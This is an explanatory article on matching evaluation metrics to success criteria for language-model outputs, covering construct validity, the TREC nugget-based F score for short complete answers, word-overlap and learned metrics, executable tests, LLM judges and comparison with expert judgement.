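# Choosing an evaluation metric that fits the success criterion, and testing it against expert judgement

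## Criterion, construct and metric

An evaluation measures how well a system does a job. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one. The evaluator gives it a set of tasks, scores each output and averages the scores. People use the average to choose between systems or to decide whether one is ready for release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

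A success criterion is a statement in words of what a good output must achieve, such as "a short answer containing all the needed information". The completeness this criterion requires is a construct, a quality the evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The evaluator therefore writes a metric, a rule that turns an output into a number or a pass/fail verdict, and gives it to a grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model (an LLM judge). The rule might count words, compare the output with a reference answer that someone has accepted as correct, or check off the needed facts one by one. These rules can easily rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

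### From construct to claim

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, is a convenient example because it is widely used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses its use in four linked parts. The construct, which the paper calls the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems and give a short answer. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. The claim is what someone concludes from the score, for instance that one model reasons better than another.

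Errors can arise between any two of these. A model may fail a problem because it misread the story or because it set up the sum correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to avoid such mistakes. Bean and colleagues would rather let models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that results do not depend on which models had a calculator. A model may also get a problem right without much reasoning. Performance dropped significantly when researchers tested models on a new set of similar questions, so the models had probably seen the test questions, or close variants of them, in training, a problem known as contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they see a problem when readers take results on "math problems" as a measure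 of "logical reasoning".

People often claim more than a benchmark measured. Keller, Steed and Bergman give an example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which the claim is about mathematical reasoning but the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. The broader claim is tempting because, as Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users do not care about any particular benchmark; they care whether the system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) states the general rule that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, "This model solves most grade-school word problems" needs little evidence beyond the score,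 while "This model can reason" needs a good deal more.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a method from the social sciences for locating such problems. They start from the background concept, meaning everything people might have in mind when they use a word like "reasoning". The evaluator narrows this to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to measure what the definition covers, and applies the instrument to get measurements. People can then debate the definition without reading any scoring code, and debate the code without reopening the definition. In the short-answer example, the definition should settle whether "all the needed information" includes a safety warning that the user did not ask for, and a doctor or a customer can join that discussion. Evaluating the instrument includes checking whether the grader still recognises the warning after the system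 has paraphrased it. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves it unclear exactly what the instrument measures.

### Vague criteria and specific ones

Practical advice usually starts with wording the success criterion precisely. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, guidance for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, asks for criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. Its example of a bad criterion is "The model should classify sentiments well", which leaves people room to disagree about whether a model has met it. The good version can be checked with a test, because it requires an F1 score of at least 0.85 on 10,000 diverse Twitter posts held back for testing, a 5% improvement on the developers' current baseline.

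F1 is built from precision and recall, which come up wherever a grader or a filter sorts things into two piles. Precision is the share of the items picked out that really belong. Recall is the share of the items that really belong that the filter picked out. Bean and colleagues provide a small example from their own work, since they used a language model to screen papers for a literature review and compared its decisions with human ones on 50 papers. The model kept 10. The humans agreed about 8 of those and rejected 2, and they also wanted 1 paper that the model had thrown out. Model and humans both rejected the other 39. So:

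- precision = 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%
- recall = 8 / (8 + 1) = 89%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84%

Accuracy would have looked better, at 94% (47 of 50 right), but a filter that rejected every paper would have scored 82% (41 of 50) with a recall of zero. This is why people use precision and recall when the items they are looking for are rare.

F1 has a weakness too, because it can give the same score to classifiers that make different mistakes. A classifier looking for angry customers scores 0.85 if precision and recall are both 85%, or if precision is perfect and recall is only 74%. If missing an angry customer is much worse than misreading a contented one, the first classifier is much better, but the criterion as written doesn't distinguish them. Anthropic's longer version of the example partly addresses this by adding that 90% of errors should cause inconvenience and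 not "egregious error". But a note concedes that a developer would have to define both terms, which reopens the argument about wording.

A criterion can be specific and still concern the wrong thing. The same guidance rejects "Safe outputs" as too vague and proposes that, over 10,000 trials, the company's content filter should flag less than 0.1% of outputs for toxicity. That target is clear, but a developer could improve the score by installing a weaker filter, without changing the system. The target also covers only what the filter catches, and safety is broader than that. A courteous reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine contains nothing toxic and would pass. This is a false accept, an output that the metric passes and an expert would reject. False rejects also occur. In an engineering post on testing AI agents, Anthropic describes a model that "failed" the evaluation as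 written but had found a better solution for the user.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Random error scatters the results of repeated measurements, while systematic error shifts them all in the same direction. Averaging over more raters or test items reduces random error but not a bias that they all share. A program that counts words is perfectly reliable because it always returns the same count for the same answer, but that count is a nearly worthless measure of completeness.

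Language models can behave a little like the word counter. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators scored models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more (a coefficient of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the humans did (0.09), yet each judge correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of the human scores. The paper interprets this as a pattern that the judges share with one another but that differs from human judgement. That may well be right, but the average score of annotators who agree so little is a poor standard for comparison, and their disagreement probably explains some of the weakness in the correlations.

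No single test establishes validity. The classic division of the evidence comes from psychology, in Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

A test has content validity when its items fairly sample the full range of situations the tester cares about and its scoring covers every part of the construct. A test with only billing questions, for example, would lack content validity for an assistant that also handles returns. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual failing as covering only "an easily measurable subset".

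Criterion validity concerns the relation between a test's score and an outside measure that the tester already trusts. (This "criterion" is the outside measure, not the success criterion.) The validity is predictive if the outside measure comes later, as when a test score is used to forecast job performance. It is concurrent if both come at about the same time, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of a multiple-choice spelling test that is to replace dictation.

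Construct validity becomes the issue when there is no criterion or set of tasks that everyone accepts as adequate. The tester then has to work out how scores should behave if they measure the construct, and check whether they do. Cronbach and Meehl give the hypothetical example of a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which is encouraging. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which matters just as much because it helps rule out the possibility that the test measures academic ambition. Many later writers, including Bean and colleagues, use "construct validity" to mean validity as a whole and treat the other kinds of validity as evidence for it.

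Agreement with experts is criterion evidence, usually concurrent. The experts and the metric score the same outputs, and the evaluator checks whether the two sets of scores correlate. Cronbach and Meehl's example of a contemporary criterion is a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Chehbouni and colleagues classify the same comparison as convergent validity, which is agreement between a measure of a construct and another that researchers have already validated. Treating the experts as the criterion assumes that they are right, so every disagreement counts against the metric, whereas treating them as one more measurement leaves open whether the metric or the experts are wrong.

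Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They doubt that this is better evidence of rigidity than whether a patient counts the dots in a test figure. They also recall that psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgement. Teachers' opinions had been essential for validating the test at first, but they no longer overrode it once other kinds of evidence had accumulated. Wallach and colleagues similarly object that AI researchers often check an instrument only against a labelled dataset, and they call this a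 "single, very narrow definition of validity".

### What benchmark designers do

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this work benchmark designers do. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and the language-model screening described above cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. They found the following about metrics.

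| Metric | Share of benchmarks using it at least partly | Share using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match (partial credit against a correct answer) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact match suits a multiple-choice letter or the answer to a sum. It would not work for answers that should be short but complete, because two complete answers rarely use the same words. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so for most of them a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence that the benchmark was valid, but merely suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones was enough to count.

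A benchmark may be valid even if the article describing it offers no evidence of validity, but readers then have to check it themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from these results that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

The review has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of them influential. It covers articles only up to 2024, so the 17.1% figure for LLM judges probably understates current practice. The screening model may have discarded relevant papers, and the estimate that it caught 89% of relevant papers is based on nine papers.

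The coding was also inconsistent. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their answers matched about 68% of the time on average. They agreed 54% of the time on whether the authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity. Their selections overlapped by 55% on which metrics a benchmark used, a question that allowed several answers. They also agreed only 54% of the time on whether an article defined its construct, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would match 50% of the time, so the review's finding that 78.2% of articles offer a definition deserves little weight. Exact match's wide lead over every other metric would probably survive a second round of coding, but the gap between LLM judges and human ratings might not.

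## A worked case, scoring short answers that contain all the needed information

In the early 2000s, researchers on question answering had to turn almost exactly this criterion into a metric. Responses to questions like "Who is Colin Powell?" were much harder to grade than responses to questions like "How many calories are there in a Big Mac?", because they could be partly right rather than simply right or wrong. In *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman wrote that a metric for such responses should reward a larger number of relevant facts, favor the shorter of two answers with the same facts, and reflect that some facts matter more than others.

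Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003) describes how she built the metric and tested it in a small pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST then used the metric for several years in the question-answering track of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on the same questions.

### From the words to a formula

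The graders, whom NIST calls assessors, broke each subject into nuggets. A nugget is a single fact that an assessor can mark as either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor read the question author's own definition and all the systems' responses, listed the nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good definition must contain. Later papers call the others "okay". The assessor then marked the nuggets in each response, counting a repeated nugget once. The wording does not have to match, so assessors have to use judgement. For the question "Who is Al Sharpton?", an assessor had to decide whether "New York civil rights activist" contains the nugget "Harlem civil rights leader".

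Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that a response contains, and it can be calculated directly from these marks. It measures whether a response has "all the needed information" but not whether it is "short", so a system that answered every question by returning the entire collection of news articles would get perfect recall.

Recall is usually paired with precision, which here would be the share of the facts in a response that are on the assessor's list. To compute it, someone has to count all the facts in the response, including the useless ones. Assessors tried this before the pilot and found it unworkable. Voorhees asks how many concepts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", and any answer from one to about five seems defensible.

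She therefore borrowed a substitute from the evaluation of summaries, namely length. A response earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed nugget it contains, and it loses precision only if it runs over. The whole metric is:

- recall: R = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets listed
- allowance = 100 × listed nuggets found, whether vital or okay
- precision: P = 1 if the length is within the allowance; otherwise P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length
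- final score: F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

When a response exceeds its allowance, its precision is the allowance divided by the length, so a response three times as long as its allowance has a precision of one third. Okay nuggets add to the allowance but not to recall, so including one leaves a system's score roughly unchanged.

The formulas define "short" as at most 100 characters per useful fact, so two responses with the same four nuggets get the same precision even if one has 120 characters and the other 390. A false statement lowers the score exactly as much as a true but useless one of the same length. This would matter more for a language model that writes its own sentences than it did for the pilot's systems, which retrieved fragments of text from documents.

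F is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, and β sets the weights. Recall gets β² / (β² + 1) of the total weight, which is half at β = 1 (the ordinary F1 score), 90% at β = 3 and 96% at β = 5. Voorhees used 5 and called the value arbitrary. She chose a high value because the assessors had stressed content in their own opinion scores and because length is a crude stand-in for precision.

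### One answer at three values of β

Voorhees illustrates the scoring with the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?". The assessor listed six nuggets. Three were vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The other three were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography and his activism for human embryo research. The system returned five fragments of text, which together covered the nuggets for actor, accident and spinal cord activism. One fragment read only "the name attraction", and none covered his treatment.

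Recall is therefore 2/3, and the three nuggets earn an allowance of 300 characters. The fragments come to about 170 characters, so P = 1. At β = 5:

F = 26 × 1 × 0.667 / (25 × 1 + 0.667) = 0.675

If the system had padded these fragments with irrelevant text to ten times their length, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to 300 / 1,700, or 0.18. The table adds another hypothetical response that is just as long but includes the treatment, which raises its allowance to 400.

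| Response | Length | R | P | F at β = 1 | F at β = 3 | F at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As returned, treatment missing | 170 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Padded, treatment missing | 1,700 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Padded, treatment included | 1,700 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Making the response ten times longer lowers its score by only about 0.07 at β = 5, but by more than half a point at β = 1. The ranking also changes, with the brief, incomplete response scoring much higher than the long, complete one at β = 1 and lower at β = 3 or 5.

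The complete response can grow to 600 characters at β = 1, 2,200 at β = 3 and 5,400 at β = 5 before its score drops to that of the brief one. The last is roughly a thousand words, which few people would call a short answer to "Who is Christopher Reeve?". With β = 5, F mainly measures completeness, with a penalty for extreme length. Because β determines how much brevity counts, an evaluator who needs short answers should choose it deliberately, perhaps by showing experts pairs of answers like these and asking which they prefer.

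### The pilot's test against people

Six contractors in a research programme sponsored by the US Department of Defense submitted eight sets of responses, labelled A to H, to 25 questions. Two assessors, one of whom had written the question, judged each response independently. Before listing any nuggets, they gave each response two opinion scores from 0 to 10. A high content score meant the response had most of the information it should and little that was misleading. A high organisation score meant the important information came first and little or nothing was irrelevant. Voorhees combined the two scores, giving content much more weight. The assessors then marked the nuggets, and she used their marks to compute F scores at β = 5. The resulting rankings, best system first, were as follows.

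| Basis of the ranking | Judged by the question's author | Judged by the other assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion scores | F A D E B G C H | F A E G D B H C |
| F scores at β = 5 | F A D G E B C H | F A G D E B C H |

All four rankings put system F first and system A second, with C and H at the bottom. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight systems, the metric and the assessors' opinions order 2 differently when the question's author is the judge and 3 when the other assessor is. The two sets of opinions order 4 pairs differently, so the metric agreed with the assessors at least as well as they agreed with each other. The metric's two rankings differ only in the order of systems D and G, whose scores are nearly equal (0.568 and 0.562 on the question authors' judgements).

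Voorhees also tried two lower values of β on the authors' judgements, which produced the rankings G F D A E C H B and G D F A E C H B. These rankings differ from the authors' opinions on 8 and 9 pairs of systems, respectively. System G, whose responses averaged 165 characters, rose from fourth place to first, while B, whose responses averaged 1,237, fell from sixth to last.

The agreement at β = 5 arises partly because the combined opinion score stressed content and Voorhees chose β to reflect that, so it is weaker evidence for β = 5 than it appears. Irrelevant text could lower only the organisation score, which worked badly. Assessors used different default scores when a response had a single entry, and their organisation scores closely followed their content scores. The opinions therefore contained little information about brevity, and the two systems that assessors liked best averaged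 936 and 1,121 characters. The pilot supports F at β = 5 as a measure of whether a response has the right content, but it hardly tests whether the response is short.

Eight systems are enough to rule out luck, since a random ordering would come within 2 pairs of the authors' opinion ranking less than once in a thousand tries. But some of these systems were easy to tell apart. System H always returned a single snippet, averaging 34 characters, so almost any metric that counts facts would have ranked it near the bottom.

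The pilot is too small to separate systems with similar scores, or to show that 5 is a better value of β than 4. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that, on a test of 50 definition questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. The pilot had half as many questions, and system F beat system A by only 0.08 on the authors' judgements.

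Assessors are also inconsistent. In 2004, 13 pairs of submissions contained identical responses to the questions of this type, but assessors scored at least one question differently in nine pairs. Average scores within a pair differed by up to 0.012, twice the gap between systems D and G on the authors' judgements in the pilot.

All these comparisons are at the system level, between averages over many questions. They don't show whether F gives the better of two answers to the same question a higher score. Anyone who wants to pass or fail individual answers needs to know this, but the pilot has no figures on it.

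NIST kept β = 5 for the 2003 conference and lowered it to 3 in 2004. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reports that the higher value had turned out to favour recall too heavily. The paper also introduced a program that matches nuggets by counting shared words.

### Other ways to encode "short"

The 100-character allowance is a choice, like β, and Smucker, Allan and Dachev tested it on people in *Human Question Answering Performance using an Interactive Information Retrieval System*. At TREC 2007, they gave eight NIST assessors a search engine and ten minutes per question to find answers to questions the assessors had written themselves. The assessors saved what they found and later graded it. Their precision averaged only 0.427, or about 0.49 without one assessor who had network trouble and scored zero throughout. The assessors used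 roughly 278 characters per nugget.

Much of the difference seems to come from whether assessors pasted excerpts or wrote summaries. On one question, an assessor covered 11 of 14 nuggets but used 1,891 characters against an allowance of 1,100, for a precision of 0.58. Another assessor, who typed summaries instead of copying sentences, fitted three nuggets into 196 characters and got a precision of 1. The allowance is easier to meet with summaries than with excerpts, so it may suit a language model better than it suited these assessors.

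Smucker and colleagues also compared the assessors with the automatic systems, and the result depended on β. At β = 3, the assessors scored 0.347 and the average system scored 0.353. At β = 1, the assessors scored 0.333, about twice the systems' 0.167. Developers had probably tuned their systems for β = 3, the official setting, which would have helped the systems at that value.

A hard limit is simpler. The evaluator either fails any answer over, say, 100 words or cuts it off there, then scores recall on what is left. Nobody has to choose β, and users can understand the rule. But a 101-word answer can fail when a 100-word answer passes, and a 30-word answer gets no credit for being shorter. The same limit also applies to questions that need two facts and questions that need ten, whereas Voorhees's allowance grows with the number of facts found. The limit also has to be low enough to constrain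 answers. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly) describes a set of complex questions with a limit of 7,000 characters, well over a thousand words, and the organisers still used F as the main score.

Another option is to report completeness and length as separate scores, for example "contains 92% of the vital facts, median length 60 words". This avoids a hidden weighting between the two, but it produces a winner only when one system is at least as good on both. Length should be counted rather than judged, because the pilot's assessors did not manage to keep their two opinion scores separate.

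In *Is Question Answering Better Than Information Retrieval?*, Lin (2007) objects that a single F score hides the trade-off between recall and length, and plots recall against length instead. After each sentence of a response, he records how many characters the reader has read and what share of the facts has appeared. In his example, two questions ask when the comet Hale-Bopp was discovered and how often it approaches the Earth. The first sentence of the response has 105 characters and answers one question, and the second has 130 and answers the other, so recall is 0.5 at 105 characters and 1.0 at 235. To average over many topics, Lin rounds each length up to the next multiple of 50 and takes the mean recall at each step.

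An evaluator can read the curve at whatever length users will accept, which may be short for someone with a 30-minute deadline and long for someone writing an article. The plots let Lin compare systems that return different kinds of output. On simple factual questions from 2004, he could not tell whether using the median question-answering system was better than reading sentences from the articles that an ordinary search engine found.

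Curves and F scores can give different results. Dang and colleagues report that in 2006 the best automatic system scored 0.268 and a baseline that retrieved sentences with a search engine scored 0.264, yet the curves suggested that the baseline delivered more information at the same length. That gap in F is too small to mean much. A stronger example is a system with human help, whose F score rose from 0.316 to 0.350 after its developers had consulted the assessors, although its curve hardly moved. Dang and colleagues do not explain the divergence. One possible reason is that F penalises the length of the whole response, while a curve shows only what has appeared up to each point.

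### Other ways to encode "needed"

The division into vital and okay nuggets causes trouble when the vital list is short. A response with no vital nuggets has zero recall and therefore an F score of zero, however many okay nuggets it contains. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the example of a question about the F-16 fighter whose only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. The median score across all submitted systems was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005, and the metric can barely distinguish between systems on such questions.

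In their remedy, the nugget pyramid, several assessors each mark every nugget as vital or okay. A nugget's weight is the number of "vital" votes it received divided by the highest number that any nugget for that question received. Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets found divided by the total weight of all nuggets listed, and precision stays the same.

They collected ten sets of votes, including NIST's own. For the question about AARP, an American organisation for older people, the four nuggets NIST had called vital got weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the five okay ones got 0.2 or less. The nine weights add up to 3.9. The two kinds of recall compare as follows.

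| Nuggets in the answer | Recall, vital/okay | Recall, pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers do most of its work (okay, 0.2) | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus "largest seniors organization" (vital, 1.0) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| All four vital nuggets and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The last row shows that the pyramid slightly changes the criterion. Under the original rule, an answer with the four vital nuggets has everything it needs. With weights, it must also mention facts such as income from product endorsements, which one assessor in ten considered vital, to get full marks. Votes also measure how widely people recognise a fact's importance, which is a problem if some assessors know more than others. If only one assessor in ten knows that a drug interaction is dangerous, a warning about it will get very little weight.

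The pyramid reduces the number of questions with a median score of zero to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. Its rankings of systems also agreed better with those from individual assessors' votes than NIST's official judgements did. The average Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93 to 0.94 for the pyramid, while the official judgements had averaged 0.88 to 0.92 with the other nine assessors. Part of this improvement is automatic, because each assessor's votes went into the pyramid. Two assessors were enough for most of the gain in agreement, but Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five because more votes also reduce the number of zero medians.

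NIST first used pyramids on a large scale in 2006. Dang and colleagues found that pyramid scores and a single assessor's scores correlated at 0.987 for systems' averages and at 0.870 for individual questions. The choice of method hardly affects which system ranks first, but it can matter considerably for a single answer. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, concluded from the same data that the extra assessors' votes made the evaluation more stable and better at distinguishing responses, for little additional effort.

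The same problem has returned with language models. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) studies scores that use a model to split an answer into claims and check each against a trusted source. The model does the counting that Voorhees's assessors found unworkable. But precision here is the share of claims that are true, so padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims does not lower it. An evaluator who wants short answers still needs a separate measure of length.

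Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 questions and requests. They then had it make two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For the question of which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified copy changes "Apache" to "Sioux" and leaves almost everything else alone. GPT-4o also labelled claims and nuggets as vital or less important, and the researchers computed scores on the vital ones only. Their results for questions with a single correct answer, in per cent, were:

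| Score | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any vital claim wrong | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers with any vital nugget missing | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Wanner and colleagues call the existing scores insensitive, which is fairer to say of precision than of recall. Precision cannot detect an omission, because deleting a true claim leaves the others true. Recall falls by almost a third when the key fact is missing, although it falls by almost half when only vital nuggets count.

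The strict test in the fifth row catches about 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of those may contain real errors, but a developer who used this test as a pass/fail rule should expect many false rejects. For open-ended requests such as a biography, requiring every vital nugget is almost useless, because at least one was missing from 87% of the unaltered answers and 91% of those with the key information removed. Requiring "all the needed information" works best when the list is short. These open-ended requests averaged about ten vital nuggets, while the single-answer questions averaged about three.

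GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose what to remove, labelled what was vital and did the grading. The experiment therefore shows that the scores respond to what GPT-4o labels vital, and experts might draw up a different list. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a tool that leaves that decision to people, who pick the nuggets while language models match them to answers. Wanner and colleagues also considered giving each claim its own weight, but they leave open how to set the weights. They think the weights would have to follow users' preferences and might differ by type of question.

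## Kinds of metric and what each assumes

Scoring by nuggets depends on a grader who can recognise a fact in unfamiliar wording. Some metrics don't use this ability and others rely on a language model for it, so their errors differ.

Suppose an assistant answers customers' questions about a water filter, and the reference answer to one question is "Replace the filter every three months". The table shows the scores for three other answers, ignoring capitalization. The checklist has two items: the answer tells the customer to replace the filter, and it gives the interval as three months.

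| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-1 recall | BLEU | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fit a new filter once a quarter" (correct) | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| "Replace the filter every six months" (wrong) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1 of 2 |
| "Replace the filter every three months or whenever you like" (bad advice) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 2 of 2 |

### Comparison with a reference answer

Exact match suits criteria that only one answer can meet. It assumes that the reference is correct and that the evaluator has listed every acceptable form of it. If both assumptions hold, false accepts are mostly lucky guesses and memorised answers. False rejects are the usual problem. For example, "3 months" fails if the evaluator listed only "three months". Adding alternatives to the list works for names and dates, but not for answers such as advice to a customer to change a filter, which can be worded in too many ways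 to list.

Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. The correct paraphrase shares only "filter" with the six-word reference and scores 1/6, while the answer with the wrong interval shares five words and scores 5/6. Other versions of ROUGE count longer sequences of words.

BLEU is built on precision, the share of the output's words and word sequences that also appear in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. BLEU is the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to four words, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. For "Replace the filter every six months", which is long enough to escape the penalty:

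- single words: 5 of 6
- two-word sequences: 3 of 5
- three-word sequences: 2 of 4
- four-word sequences: 1 of 3
- BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) = 0.54

The correct paraphrase gets 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Both metrics assume that good outputs reuse the reference's words and that every word matters equally. This is likely to produce false accepts when an answer changes one crucial word, and false rejects when it paraphrases the reference. Adjusting the pass mark doesn't help in this example because both wrong answers score higher than the correct one.

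Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, and others later applied them more widely. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) surveys how well such metrics track human judgement and finds contradictory results even for a single metric. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE-1 was the weakest version and ROUGE-4 the strongest on a set of news summaries, but Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found that ROUGE-1 agreed best with people on a different dataset. Agreement with people also depends on the reference texts. When Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the reference summaries in well-known news datasets with ones by freelance writers, a version of ROUGE correlated better with people's ratings of faithfulness.

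According to Novikova and colleagues (2017), also in the survey, overlap metrics are better at identifying poor systems than at separating middling ones from good ones. They may therefore be a quick way to detect a broken system, but they are a poor way to choose between two decent ones. Oliva and colleagues consider them especially useful when the output is short or has to match the reference closely. The filter example is a reason for caution with short outputs, where a single word can decide whether the answer is right.

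Researchers developed learned similarity metrics to handle paraphrases. BERTScore, a widely used example, uses a language model to turn each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so a text can get some credit for using "quarter" where the other uses "months". Such metrics suit criteria about general content, such as whether a summary covers the same topics as a reference.

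This kind of metric assumes that texts with similar vectors mean the same thing. But "three" and "six" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so the answer with the wrong interval would probably still score high. Oliva and colleagues describe the same weakness for negation, where two sentences with opposite meanings can get similar vectors. False rejects are more likely in specialised subjects and in languages that were rare in the underlying model's training data.

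### Executable tests

An executable test is a program that runs the output or checks a property of it. A test of code calls it with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, and a solution usually counts as correct only if it passes every test. A test of ordinary text can check, for example, that an answer has at most 60 words.

Executable tests fit criteria about what an output does, regardless of how it is written. Two programs without a line in common can both pass the same tests, so word overlap is a poor measure of whether code works. The survey by Oliva and colleagues includes evidence of this. Liguori and colleagues (2023) compared metrics on generated attack code and found that BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 failed to estimate whether the code was correct. Exact match and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, correlated best with people's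 judgements.

Using a test suite as a metric assumes that it tests everything the criterion requires and nothing else. If the only test of a sorting function is the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. A correct function may also fail because a test expects an error message with specific wording that the instructions never mentioned.

Evaluators can sometimes change the task so that a program can check it. If the filter assistant also had to put the interval in a separate field as a number of months, the program would only need to check whether that number is 3. Paraphrasing would no longer affect the score, but the evaluation would no longer show whether the sentence the customer reads is correct.

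### Checklists and rubrics applied by an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the output and written instructions. With a checklist, it marks each item yes or no, and a program adds up the answers. With a rubric that describes each grade, it may give a single overall grade, such as 4 out of 6. LLM judges suit criteria that need interpretation, and paraphrases cause little difficulty because a capable model can match "a quarter" with "three months".

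A checklist assumes that its author has thought of everything that matters. In the filter example, it correctly passes the paraphrase and fails the wrong interval, but it also passes "or whenever you like", because both listed facts are present. Adding the item "adds nothing that undermines the instruction" would catch this, but someone would have to foresee the need for it. A checklist can also reject an output that meets the criterion in a way the author did not expect, such as telling the customer to follow the filter's own warning light. An overall grade requires less foresight because the judge can object to anything, but the reason for a low grade is less clear.

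Both formats also assume the judge applies the instructions as an expert would. Oliva and colleagues report that judges may favour long and polished answers over accurate ones, and that different prompts can produce different scores for the same quality. They also cite Chiang and Lee (2023), who found that asking judges to explain their ratings significantly improved the correlation with human ratings.

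### Direct human rating

People can also grade the outputs or choose the better of two, and the evaluator averages the results. This method suits criteria about readers' reactions, such as whether an answer is clear or tactful. It assumes that the raters understand the criterion the same way and know enough to apply it. Raters without that knowledge will accept fluent mistakes and may reject correct answers that look unfamiliar.

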